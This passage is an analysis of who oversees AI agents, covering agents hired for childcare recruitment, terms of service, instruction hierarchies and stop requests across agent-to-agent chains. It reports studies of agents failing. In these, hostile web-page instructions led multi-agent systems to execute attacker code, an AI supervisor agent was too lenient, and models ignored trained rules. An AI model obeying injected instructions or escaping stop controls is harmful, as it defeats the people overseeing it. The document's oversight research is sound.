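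Robinhood's newer agents are harder to describe as outside tools, since Robinhood itself offers them. According to Roberts, the company says that hosting agents is not financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend. But an agent can have permission to trade in the account overnight, which a friend usually does not. In India, a company offering such an agent through a broker's API would probably count as the broker's agent, so this argument would be much harder to make there.

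American regulators have not written new rules for customers' agents. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) cited as a model the SEC's decision in the 1990s to let electronic trading systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier rules for exchanges. The blog elmerdata notes that Atkins's July statement on the regulatory agenda announced no rule on agentic trading. It adds that his principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy does not settle who is responsible for an agent that the customer connects.

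FINRA has concentrated on agents that brokers use themselves. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it advises firms to monitor what agents can access, define when a human must be involved, log agents' actions and restrict what they can do. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA lists agents that execute trades as one type of agent and invites firms to share their experience to inform future guidance.

Britain's FCA has dealt more directly with customers who bring an agent. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes the expectations the regulator published in November 2026. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. Technology companies can't avoid authorisation by calling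 themselves technology providers. The FCA separately advises consumers that they can give an agent authority either by approving each transaction or by setting limits in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

### The same design for other agents

A version of the American rule for consumer agents would require a company between the agent and the outside world to enforce outer limits on the agent. The parent looking for a nanny could choose tighter limits, but neither the parent nor the agent could lift the outer ones. The limits in the table are invented.

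| Outer limit | Who could enforce it | What would still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £100 of payments a day | The bank or payment company | A £60 background check that nobody needed |
| 20 rejections an hour | The agent provider | An unfair rejection among the first 20 |
| Messages to 30 new people a day | The email service | One message giving a stranger the family's address |
| Access only to emails about childcare | The email service | Careless use of the CVs in those emails |

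A fixed limit would be too low for some customers. The childcare agency, for example, might need to reject 200 applicants on the day it fills a post. Under an approach modelled on the EU's vetting rules, the agency could get a higher limit by showing that it has trained overseers and a working stop procedure, and the company could review this every year. An increase for a single busy day should expire automatically, as FINRA's questions about credit limits imply.

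Under a narrow exception in the American rule, a broker can pass some controls to another regulated broker that is better placed to apply them. By analogy, an agent provider might leave the agency to check whether rejections are fair, since the agency has recruiters and duties of its own. The provider could not use its terms of service to pass the same job to a parent. Even with the agency, the provider would keep the basic limits and the power to cut off the agent.

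### Where trading differs from other tasks

Software can check an order's price and size in microseconds, and these largely determine how much harm a bad order does. When an agent rejects a job applicant, the harm doesn't depend on how many other rejections it sends. A limit of 20 rejections an hour would reduce the harm from an agent that rejected everyone, but it would not help a nanny rejected because of a gap in her employment. A provider could try using software to judge the reasons for each rejection, but it would then be relying on another AI system's opinion rather than a limit.

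Brokers are also licensed and have capital requirements, and regulators inspect them. They have a strong reason to check customers' orders because they may have to pay for them. An email service needs no licence to let an agent send rejections and loses nothing when one is unfair. A legislator could impose the same duty on email services, but would also have to create the kind of inspections and penalties that make brokers take it seriously.

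The single point of entry is the hardest feature to reproduce. A customer's orders can reach an exchange only through a member, so the member can add up everything the customer sends through it. The screening agent can reject applicants by email, by text message or through a jobs website. If each service allowed 20 rejections an hour, the agent could send 60 without breaking any limit, and none of the services would see the total. The agent provider would see it for a hosted agent, which is another reason to prefer the provider as the gatekeeper, but a parent who runs the agent at home has no such provider. Trading has a milder form of the problem, because a customer with accounts at three brokers can exceed what any one of them would have allowed.

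Outside trading, spending is the best candidate for hard limits. Payments come closest to meeting all three conditions, since the amounts are numbers, banks are licensed and most money passes through them. Bulk messaging is a weaker candidate because messages, though easy to count, can take many routes.

A government could try to create a checkpoint where none exists. India did something like this when it made brokers route individuals' algorithms through identified connections and tag the algorithms' orders. This was possible because the orders already had to pass through a broker. For email or recruitment, a similar rule would require agents to identify themselves to every service they use, and a browser agent working under a person's own login could evade the rule by appearing to be that person.

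## How terms of service and usage policies assign oversight

A company that offers an AI agent can come close to making users responsible for checking the agent's actions through the terms they accept when they sign up. American stockbrokers aren't allowed to shift responsibility for the checks on orders to ordinary customers in this way. For a parent with a personal agent, the company's terms may be the only written rule about who should oversee it.

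### What the terms require

The terms of service are the contract between provider and customer, and a usage policy lists what the customer may not do with the product. Consumers and businesses get different contracts, and the type of account usually determines which one applies. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to team and enterprise plans and its consumer terms to individual plans, including when subscribers use those plans to run its agents. A recruiter who screens applicants on an individual plan therefore works under the consumer terms.

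OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* require consumers to evaluate the system's output before using or sharing it. They also forbid consumers to use output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, including employment decisions. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the business customer solely responsible for evaluating output, with human review where appropriate. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban both consumers and business customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment and housing.

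Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions the service takes for them, and tell users not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. That advice is easier to follow for a draft than for an action, because an applicant may have read a rejection before the parent can check it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) requires human oversight and disclosure of AI use in legal, financial and employment matters, but only where the model's output is consumer-facing. It is unclear how this applies to the childcare agency, because its recruiters see the ranking but applicants see only the rejection. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate guidelines for agents.

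| Contract | Who reviews the agent's work | Who answers for its actions | When a person must review | Who can suspend access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, consumer | The user | The user | Before high-stakes actions; employment decisions are banned | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, business | The customer | The customer, including for its staff | Before high-stakes actions | OpenAI, or the customer's administrators for its own staff |
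| Anthropic, consumer | The user | The user | In high-risk, consumer-facing uses | Anthropic, without notice if it chooses |
| Anthropic, business | The customer | The customer | In high-risk, consumer-facing uses | Anthropic |

Google and Microsoft have similar rules on human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment unless a human supervises them. Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services requires appropriate human oversight of decisions that could affect someone's job opportunities. Meta's acceptable use policy for its open Llama models bans unlawful discrimination in employment but doesn't require a human reviewer. Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks the policy, but it can't switch off the copy of the model on that person's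 computer.

When one company builds an agent on another's model, responsibility can pass down through two contracts. OpenAI's business agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what people do through applications the customers have built. An agent provider that uses OpenAI's model therefore answers to OpenAI for what users do with the agent, and has an obvious reason to hold users responsible for the same things in its own terms.

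Business customers get more tools to carry out their responsibility. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a business's administrators may be able to suspend a member of staff, and those on the Enterprise plan may also be able to read logs of what staff do. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require a business to tell its users that it can access and control their data. Both companies can also move an account opened with a work email address into the employer's business account, where the employer can monitor it. This could help employers find some unsanctioned agents, but not the agent of a recruiter who signs up with a private address.

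OpenAI's two main documents for consumers are hard to reconcile. The usage policies allow a parent to let the agent reject nannies as long as a person reviews the rejections, but the consumer terms prohibit using the agent's output to make employment decisions at all. A parent who checks every rejection could therefore comply with the policies and still break the terms. The usage policies also prohibit evaluating people on their "personal traits", which might cover ranking nannies by how reliable they seem.

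### One clause, line by line

Section 14 of OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, covers the company's "dots and related agentic features". It starts by stating that the user decides how to use these features, including what access, authority and instructions to give them. This matters for the AI Act, which defines the deployer as whoever has authority over a system's use. The clause supports the view that the user has this authority and OpenAI does not. When the user is a private individual, the contract therefore assigns oversight to someone the Act exempts from deployers' duties.

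The next sentence makes the user responsible for what the agent does and shares on the user's behalf. The parent can accept this for instructions they gave, such as how much pay to offer, but less easily for a decision they neither asked for nor saw, such as the agent marking down an applicant for a gap in her employment.

The user must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Article 14 of the AI Act also adjusts oversight to the risk, but it addresses the company that designs the system. To judge what is appropriate, the parent would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes and what kind it makes, which OpenAI is much better placed to know. The most serious consequences also fall on applicants whom the parent may never meet.

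The clause gives three examples of oversight. The first is setting clear instructions. Most parents can do this, but few would think to forbid the agent from counting employment gaps until they had seen it do so. The second, setting "appropriate limits", depends on which limits the product offers. A parent can cap spending if there is a setting for it, but there may be no setting that holds rejections for approval.

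The third example is "reviewing actions and communications", which doesn't specify how many to review or when. Suppose 60 people apply and the agent sends each of them two messages. If the parent needs three minutes to read each CV and two to check each message, the review takes seven hours, probably more than the parent hoped to spend on the whole search. The parent might reasonably consider it appropriate to check only a sample. But if the agent has already sent the messages, the review can reveal an unfair rejection but not prevent it.

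Section 14 contains no penalty for a user who does none of this. OpenAI can suspend an account for breach of its terms, but it would rarely know whether a parent had read the agent's messages, and it has little commercial reason to find out. The clause is more likely to matter after something goes wrong, when OpenAI could use it to argue that the parent should have noticed. The rejected applicant is not a party to the contract and would normally have no right to enforce it.

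The same section requires users to monitor their accounts and promptly report mistaken purchases to their bank or payment company. This duty is more realistic because a bank statement shows every payment, and a wrong one often stands out.

### Whose instructions the agent follows

A contract can make a parent responsible for an agent, but whether the agent obeys the parent depends on the product's controls and on how the developer trained the model to treat instructions from different people.

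The software labels each piece of text that reaches a model as the agent provider's standing instructions, the user's requests, or material the agent has fetched, such as an email. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples in which these sources conflicted. The model learned to follow the higher-ranked instruction and ignore the part of the lower-ranked text that contradicted it. The training made the model considerably harder to manipulate, but not immune.

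OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The 2025 versions ranked OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Instructions in emails, web pages and the output of other software had no authority by default. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, models should treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what those people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. This leaves more to the model's judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, which could help a parent who gives vague instructions but also makes the agent's choices harder to predict.

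Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It ranks three kinds of "principal", meaning those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are the businesses that build products on Claude. Anthropic compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer and a user to a fairly trusted member of the public. An operator can restrict what users may change, or give them more freedom, but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests.

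The agent provider is the operator of the parent's agent. If the provider's standing instructions require a person to approve every rejection, the agent should refuse when the parent tells it to skip that step. The parent can add stricter rules and, within the provider's limits, redirect or cancel the search. If the childcare agency builds its own product on the model, the agency becomes the operator and its recruiters are the users, so a senior recruiter's rule about conflicting references should prevail over a colleague's request to ignore it.

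Both companies give themselves the most authority. Under the constitution, Claude may object when Anthropic legitimately decides to stop or correct it, but should not resist. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. The user has the least authority of the provider, deployer and user, which is roughly the reverse of the contracts, where the user is responsible for what the agent does. This mismatch usually has little effect, because conflicts are rare and the agent mostly does what the user asked. When there is a conflict, though, the user may be responsible for an action that their instructions could not have changed.

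The applicant has no authority over the agent in either scheme. This is sensible when an applicant hides a line in her CV telling the agent to put her first. But it also applies when an applicant writes back to point out an error and asks for a person to look at it. Under the constitution, Claude should consider the interests of people who are not its principals, so the agent may well pass her message to the parent, but she can't require it to.

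Both companies have also tried to train models to involve people at the right moment. The constitution asks Claude to take particular care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most useful. The Model Spec of September 2025 told models working alone to stay within an agreed scope, including limits on spending and side effects, and to stop at a set time or condition unless someone renewed it. Such rules can bring a decision to the overseer, but they can't ensure that anyone is available to make it. Models also sometimes fail to follow the rules they were trained on, so a parent still needs a stop control that works even when the model ignores instructions.

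### What a contract cannot change

The AI Act assigns most roles according to what people do, so a childcare agency that uses an AI recruitment agent under its own authority is a deployer regardless of its contract with the supplier. The agency can pay the supplier to monitor the agent, but it is still accountable to the regulator if nobody competent is overseeing the agent.

Article 25(1) of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, makes a customer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Only the rule on names allows for contracts that divide the obligations differently. The rules on modification and change of purpose have no similar wording, which suggests that a business that turns a general-purpose agent into a recruitment tool can't contract out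 of the provider's role.

Article 25(2) then releases the original provider from its role for that specific system and requires it to help the new provider. The whole paragraph ceases to apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. Read literally, this exception removes the release as well as the duty to help, so a regulator could argue that the original company remains a provider alongside its customer. That reading is less likely because the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents. It might also have little effect, since a company whose product was never high-risk had few duties as its provider.

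Consumer law limits what the contract can impose on the parent, and Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves that law in place. Under the EU's 1993 Unfair Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. In *Aziz* (2013), the Court of Justice asked whether a business dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test and stops a business from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill.

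Most parents would probably agree, if asked, to give their agent clear instructions and monitor it. OpenAI's oversight clause therefore seems likely to pass the test in *Aziz*, particularly because courts must interpret an unclear term in the consumer's favour. "Appropriate" oversight would then mean the oversight an ordinary parent can exercise with the product. The clause would be much less likely to pass if OpenAI used it to avoid responsibility for a faulty product, because few parents would agree to guarantee software they can't inspect.

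The European contracts already reflect some of these limits. OpenAI promises European consumers reasonable skill and care and may suspend their access only when it acts "reasonably and objectively", while its American terms offer the service "as is". The September version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland preserved consumers' rights to a service that is of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose. But the terms that Anthropic's Irish company introduced that October also make users responsible for all actions.

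These protections apply only to consumers, and a consumer is not necessarily exempt under the AI Act. In its September terms, Anthropic counted anyone acting "wholly or mainly" outside their trade as a consumer, while Article 2(10) of the Act exempts only purely personal activity. A freelancer who mostly uses an agent for family matters could therefore be a consumer under the contract and a deployer under the Act. OpenAI has separate terms for anyone in Europe who uses a personal account for business, which limit its liability and are governed by California law. They would apply to a self-employed childminder who used a personal account to hire an assistant.

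### When the terms forbid recruitment and the parent does it anyway

If the provider's terms ban using the agent to choose between nannies and the parent does so anyway, the consequences under the AI Act depend on whether the ban is effective. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, still not final in December, a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's marketing contradicts it.

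Many current disclaimers might fail that test. Microsoft's October 2025 consumer terms for its Copilot assistant said it was for entertainment purposes only, although Microsoft promoted it for much more. OpenAI's usage policies permit high-stakes employment actions if a person reviews them, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that OpenAI has excluded recruitment. OpenAI could reply that its consumer terms do exclude recruitment and that the usage policies also cover businesses. That reply would be stronger if the consumer product refused recruitment tasks.

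| | The exclusion fails | The exclusion works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childcare agency | The provider must design for oversight, and the agency must assign an overseer | The agency probably becomes the provider as well as the deployer, without the original company's help |
| Parent | The provider must design for oversight, but nobody has to assign an overseer | The parent might become the provider; otherwise nobody has a duty under the Act to make oversight possible |

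The applicant is better off if the exclusion fails, because an experienced company then has to build the oversight tools. An effective exclusion protects her only if it stops the parent from using the agent to recruit. Otherwise, it changes only the agent's legal classification, and she faces the same agent with fewer safeguards.

The parent has a better argument than the agency for not being a provider, because typing a request does not obviously change the purpose stated in a product's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An agency that writes a recruitment procedure, configures the agent for it and trains staff to use it comes much closer to giving the product a new purpose.

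Recruitment can still be foreseeable when a provider's terms ban it. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. People who buy an agent for household tasks will predictably ask it to find a nanny. The Act requires providers to consider such misuse in their risk management only if their system is high-risk.

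Under the contract, the provider could suspend the parent, but the parent's breach gives the rejected nanny no right to have her application reconsidered.

### Whether contracts put the duty in the right place

Contracts can take effect faster than legislation and cover people it leaves out. OpenAI's latest usage policies took effect 30 days after it announced them on 21 October 2026, while EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems by 16 months. The policies already require human review, and they apply to parents hiring a nanny, whom Article 26 of the Act will not cover. A contract can also give a task to the person who knows most about it, such as having the parent rather than the provider judge which nanny suits a child.

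The Act relies on contracts where both sides have expertise. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its obligations. The same approach could work for the childcare agency, which can negotiate, ask for logs and refuse to buy. Its contract can require the supplier to report changes to the model and require the agency to check a sample of rejections each week.

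A parent has no such bargaining power and probably hasn't read the terms. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands problem", in which responsibility for an agent is split among the companies that develop and deploy it, and find that duties to share information do not adequately solve it. Consumer terms add the user to the parties who share responsibility. Each company can point to a contract that makes the next party responsible, and the user, who comes last, has the least information and usually the least power to change the agent.

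Someone can also know the purpose of a task without knowing how an agent fails at it. The parent should answer for the choice of job, the pay and any unlawful preference they express. It makes less sense to have the parent look for errors that the app never displays or that appear only across thousands of households.

A court or regulator could assess an oversight clause by asking what the product enabled the user to do. Under this test, the clause would count against a parent using the agent only if the agent had shown the decision in a form the parent could understand, left time to respond and provided a working way to stop it. A provider that blamed the parent for an unfair rejection would have to show that the parent could have seen the rejection, and the reason for it, before the agent sent it.

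## Handing oversight across companies when agents call other agents

A provider's terms can make a customer responsible for overseeing one agent, but they are much less effective when that agent passes part of its work to an agent at another company. The recruiter who accepted the terms has no contract with the second company and may not know it is involved. A handoff is the point where one agent passes a task to another, and responsibility for overseeing the task may pass with it. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which authority for the task has passed.

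### One background check, step by step

Suppose a recruiter at the childcare agency tells the agent to get background checks on three finalists. The agent contacts a background-check company's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. It downloads the company's agent card, a file that describes what the other agent can do and how to connect to it. It then presents an access token, data that shows the company's server what the caller may do. It sends the finalists' names and dates of birth and gets a task number. The background-check company's agent runs the checks, perhaps with help from the agent of a company that searches court records. The agency's agent then uses the result to rank the finalists.

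| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it | What record remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the other agent | The agent provider, and the agency if the product shows it | The agency, by allowing only approved companies | The agent card, if the provider keeps a copy |
| Proving authority | Both companies and the service that issued the token | The agency or the issuing service, by withdrawing the token | A log entry, which may or may not name the recruiter |
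| Passing the task and data | Both companies | The agency until the data leaves, then the background-check company | The message and a task number |
| Doing the check | The background-check company, and the court-records company for its part | Each company for its own part; the agency can only ask | Internal logs that the agency normally can't read |
| Using the result | The agency and its agent provider | The recruiter | The result and the new ranking |

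The agency loses direct control at the third step. After that, it can ask the other company to stop, but withdrawing the token doesn't delete a date of birth that has already been copied.

This separation is deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their plans, memory or tools. That protects trade secrets and other people's data, but it leaves the recruiter with little information for checking an odd result. Suppose the court-records company finds a conviction for someone with the same name as a finalist and a similar date of birth. Its logs record the match as weak, but the background-check company's agent receives "possible match" and reports "record found". The recruiter sees the finalist drop to third place, and nobody has asked her about the record, though she could quickly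 clear it up.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains why long chains of agents are prone to misunderstandings. Current models tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a firm rule, so each agent can pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. The paper recommends building agents that stop at an ambiguous request and challenge it or ask a person.

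### What the protocols carry and leave out

In the A2A data format, set out in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an agent card can give the name and website of the organisation that provides the agent, but it has no field for a responsible person. A company could put a person's name in the free-form data attached to a task, but other companies' agents would have no reason to look for it there. Ghumare (2026) adds in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a signature on the card shows only that nobody has altered it. A company that receives the card must decide separately whether to trust the company behind it, and there is no standard registry to help.

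Agents pass questions along the chain better than they pass stop requests. An A2A task can pause and be marked as needing authorisation. Ghumare explains that if the agent receiving this request is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up. A question from the court-records company could therefore reach the recruiter. The recruiter should send any password or token outside the chain, because every agent in the chain could otherwise read it.

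A cancel request identifies one task at one agent. The A2A specification warns that "success is not guaranteed", since the task may have finished or reached a stage at which the company can't cancel it. The request has no field for tasks that the called agent has started elsewhere, so the background-check company would have to know about the court-records search and cancel it separately. Software built on A2A may support even less. According to *Cancel Agent Task*, a documentation page for the agent framework Agno, a "canceled" status records the intention to stop but doesn't prove that the work has stopped, and the operation isn't available for remote agents.

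The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Under the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the caller keeps checking a long job's status until the job completes, fails, is cancelled or needs input. Tomašev and colleagues find that MCP has no built-in way to give a caller only partial use of a tool, and that it reports results without the reasoning behind them.

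Payment schemes provide the clearest evidence of human consent. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a cryptographically signed instruction that lets an agent spend money for someone. If the agency signs a mandate for £60, the background-check company can prove that the agency agreed to pay, and the agent can't commit the agency to more. But the signature only shows who authorised the payment, and that person may be unavailable when the check goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 doesn't verify the quality of the work, hold payment until someone has checked the work, or provide a way to recover the money.

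| Protocol | What it carries | Does it name a responsible person? | Does it pass on a stop request? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2A | Tasks, messages, status and results | No, only the provider organisation | To the next agent only, without a guarantee |
| MCP | Requests to tools, and their results | No | To the tool's server at most |
| AP2 | Signed permission to pay | It can identify who authorised the payment | No, although a spending limit caps the loss |

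Even complete logs may be hard to combine. Ghumare points out that one request can pass through A2A to an agent that uses several MCP tools, with separate logging at each layer. To reconstruct the mistaken court-records match, an investigator would need logs from three companies and a way to tell which entries belong to the same check.

### Credentials that show who delegated what

Many agents impersonate their users, as a browser agent does when it works under the recruiter's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. The background-check company could then distinguish requests the recruiter typed from those the agent sent.

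*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. A user token identifies the recruiter, using the same technology as a "sign in with" button. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The recruiter then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether it has been withdrawn. This token can also give an address for logging the agent's actions. Before running a check, the background-check company would verify the signature, both identities, the scope and the expiry date.

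The agent token could prevent some errors that a permission alone would not. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal as if it were the doctor. It can't process a specialist's video, so it gives a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

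The proposal also makes it clearer what the agency has agreed to. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation can be bound by an act that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised. A company that can read the agent's limits has less excuse for accepting an order that exceeds them. However, the proposal creates a privacy risk, because the identity service that confirms the tokens may learn which companies the agency deals with and when.

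For longer chains, *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes tokens that gain a layer at each handoff, so the last recipient can trace the whole sequence of agents back to the user. The design relies on a shared gateway and sign-on service, which a single company can set up for its own agents. It builds on the internet standard RFC 8693, which lets the recipient use the earlier names in the sequence as information but not to decide whether to grant access. The tools for use between companies are less mature. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format with an explicit delegation chain that a recipient could verify cryptographically.

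All of these credentials identify the person who gave permission, but the agency may have assigned oversight to a colleague on the night shift. A company that discovers a problem at 2 a.m. needs that colleague's contact details. A delegation token could include them, though someone would have to keep them up to date.

An existing method described in *AI Identity* at least brings a decision to a person. The identity service sends a consent request to the user's registered phone, separately from the agent's own messages. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called SUDP that ties an approval to a standard description of the operation. If the two were combined, the recruiter could receive a request to approve a court-records search on one named finalist, in terms the agent had not written.

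### Narrowing permission at each step

An agent that passes on a task should pass on only the access the task requires. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the sign-in standard, requires this. Under the proposal, no agent may grant more permission than it holds, and companies must check the whole chain of delegation. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets companies cap the length of the chain.

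In the childcare example, the agency's agent can read 60 applications, send messages and book interviews. It might let the background-check company see three finalists' names and dates of birth until Friday. The background-check company could then involve one other company, which would get one finalist's details for an hour and could not pass them on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines other limits, including permissions that apply only under stated conditions, such as within one region, and permissions that require approval from several people.

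Tomašev and colleagues suggest access tokens that each holder can restrict further. The agency's token might let the background-check company read one folder, and that company could restrict it to one file before passing it on. The paper also proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent's side must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and get new authority from a person. It reports no trial of these designs.

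South and colleagues argue that limits on data and tools are more reliable than written instructions about the task, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the agent. But access limits don't prevent poor judgement. The court-records company needed the finalist's name and date of birth, had permission to use them and still matched her to the wrong person. The agency also relies on each company to enforce the limits on its own systems.

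### Whether a stop request reaches the end

Suppose the chain has four links between the agency's agent and the last company's agent, and each link passes on a stop request with probability 0.95. If the links fail independently, the request reaches the last agent with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. In almost one case in five, some agent keeps working after the recruiter believes everything has stopped.

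| Number of links | Each link works 95% of the time | Each link works 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 66% | 92% |

For a stop command to reach the end of the chain 99% of the time, each of the four links would have to work about 99.75% of the time. The number of companies matters as well as the length of the chain. If the agency's agent calls one company and that company calls three others, there are still four links, and the chance that every agent stops is still 81%.

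Assuming that links fail independently is a simplification. If all the companies used the same software, their links might fail together, and a cancellation request could get through nearly 95% of the time. But a single bug could then stop cancellation in thousands of chains at once.

If permissions expire unless someone renews them, access can end even when a stop request doesn't arrive. For example, if every permission lasts ten minutes, the recruiter can stop renewing it, and the last company's access ends within ten minutes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes this temporary permission from ownership. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's authority ends automatically at the second time, but Alice remains the accountable owner.

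However, a communication fault now stops legitimate work. A two-hour search with ten-minute permissions needs 11 renewals. If each renewal has to cross the same four links and gets only one try, the search has about a 10% chance of finishing. With three independent tries per renewal, the chance rises to about 93%. Longer permissions would cause fewer interruptions but let a faulty agent run longer, so the right length depends on how much harm the agent could do before the permission expires.

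The last company could instead ask the agency directly whether the permission is still valid, using the address in the delegation token. This replaces four links with one, but the agency's server must always be available, and the companies in between may not want to reveal their suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that would cancel permissions across the whole chain when a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour.

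Withdrawing permission is harder when customers share an agent. The court-records company's agent may serve hundreds of customers, and stopping the agency's search shouldn't stop theirs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA that protects other customers by withdrawing one link in the chain but keeping access to a shared agent open while another valid route remains. But if two recruiters had each authorised the same search, it would keep running after one withdrew permission, because the other's would still apply.

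An expiry time works only if the receiving company checks it before each action, because an agent that checks only at the start could keep acting for hours after that time has passed.

### How interacting agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts study records of several popular systems in which agents divide up programming, mathematics and other tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example because one withheld information, ignored another's contribution or didn't ask about an unclear request. Turning "possible match" into "record found" would be a failure of this sort.

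The arrangement of the agents affects how far an error spreads. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Huang and colleagues made agents faulty or inserted errors into their messages, then measured the effect on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two arrangements. This supports giving one party an overall view, though in the experiment that party was an agent rather than a person.

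An AI agent may supervise another poorly. In the second phase of its vending-machine experiment, Anthropic added a chief executive agent to keep the shopkeeper agent disciplined. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, which may explain why they shared this weakness.

Agents can also choose their partners badly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. All the models they tested favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. An agency that let its agent pick a background-check company might therefore get the one that replied first.

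Attackers can exploit the trust between agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov placed hostile instructions on web pages that one agent would read. Systems whose agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software coordinating the agents. Some attacks worked even when each agent would have refused the harmful action by itself, because the other agents treated the first agent's report of the page as a legitimate next step.

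These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The agents also ran in a system that one research team controlled and could inspect. Separate companies would know less about each other's agents, so the experiments may understate how hard it is to find and stop a fault across a real chain.

### Three ways to assign the duty

The AI Act comes closest to having each company oversee its own agent. By analogy with the European Commission's example of a firm that commissions an advertisement, the childcare agency would be the deployer of its own agent, and the background-check company would be the deployer of the agent that runs the check. Each would assign an overseer if its system were high-risk. Both overseers could do their jobs properly and still miss the mistaken match, because the weak evidence is in one company's logs and the harm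 occurs in the other's ranking. The stop control that Article 14 requires applies to "the system", which doesn't obviously include tasks running at another company.

If the company that starts the chain is responsible throughout, the finalist has only one organisation to complain to. Tomašev and colleagues adopt a version of this principle, in which each party answers for the whole task it accepted, including any part it passed on. The agency can reasonably bear that responsibility if it chooses the background-check company, sets conditions and can refuse a result it can't verify. It has less control over a court-records company it has never heard of. The rule also helps little when a parent starts the chain, because the parent usually has no duty to oversee even the first agent.

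Data protection law already requires written duties to pass down the chain. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller must have a contract with any processor, a company that handles personal data for it. The contract must limit the processor to documented instructions and allow audits. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation, specific or general, to bring in a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any change of sub-processor so that the controller can object. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

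In Opinion 22/2024, the EU's data protection authorities advised controllers to have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available. The A2A agent card has no field for that contact person. An oversight contract based on this advice could require each company to name someone on duty, pass on a stop request within a minute, confirm when work has stopped and flag any uncertain matches.

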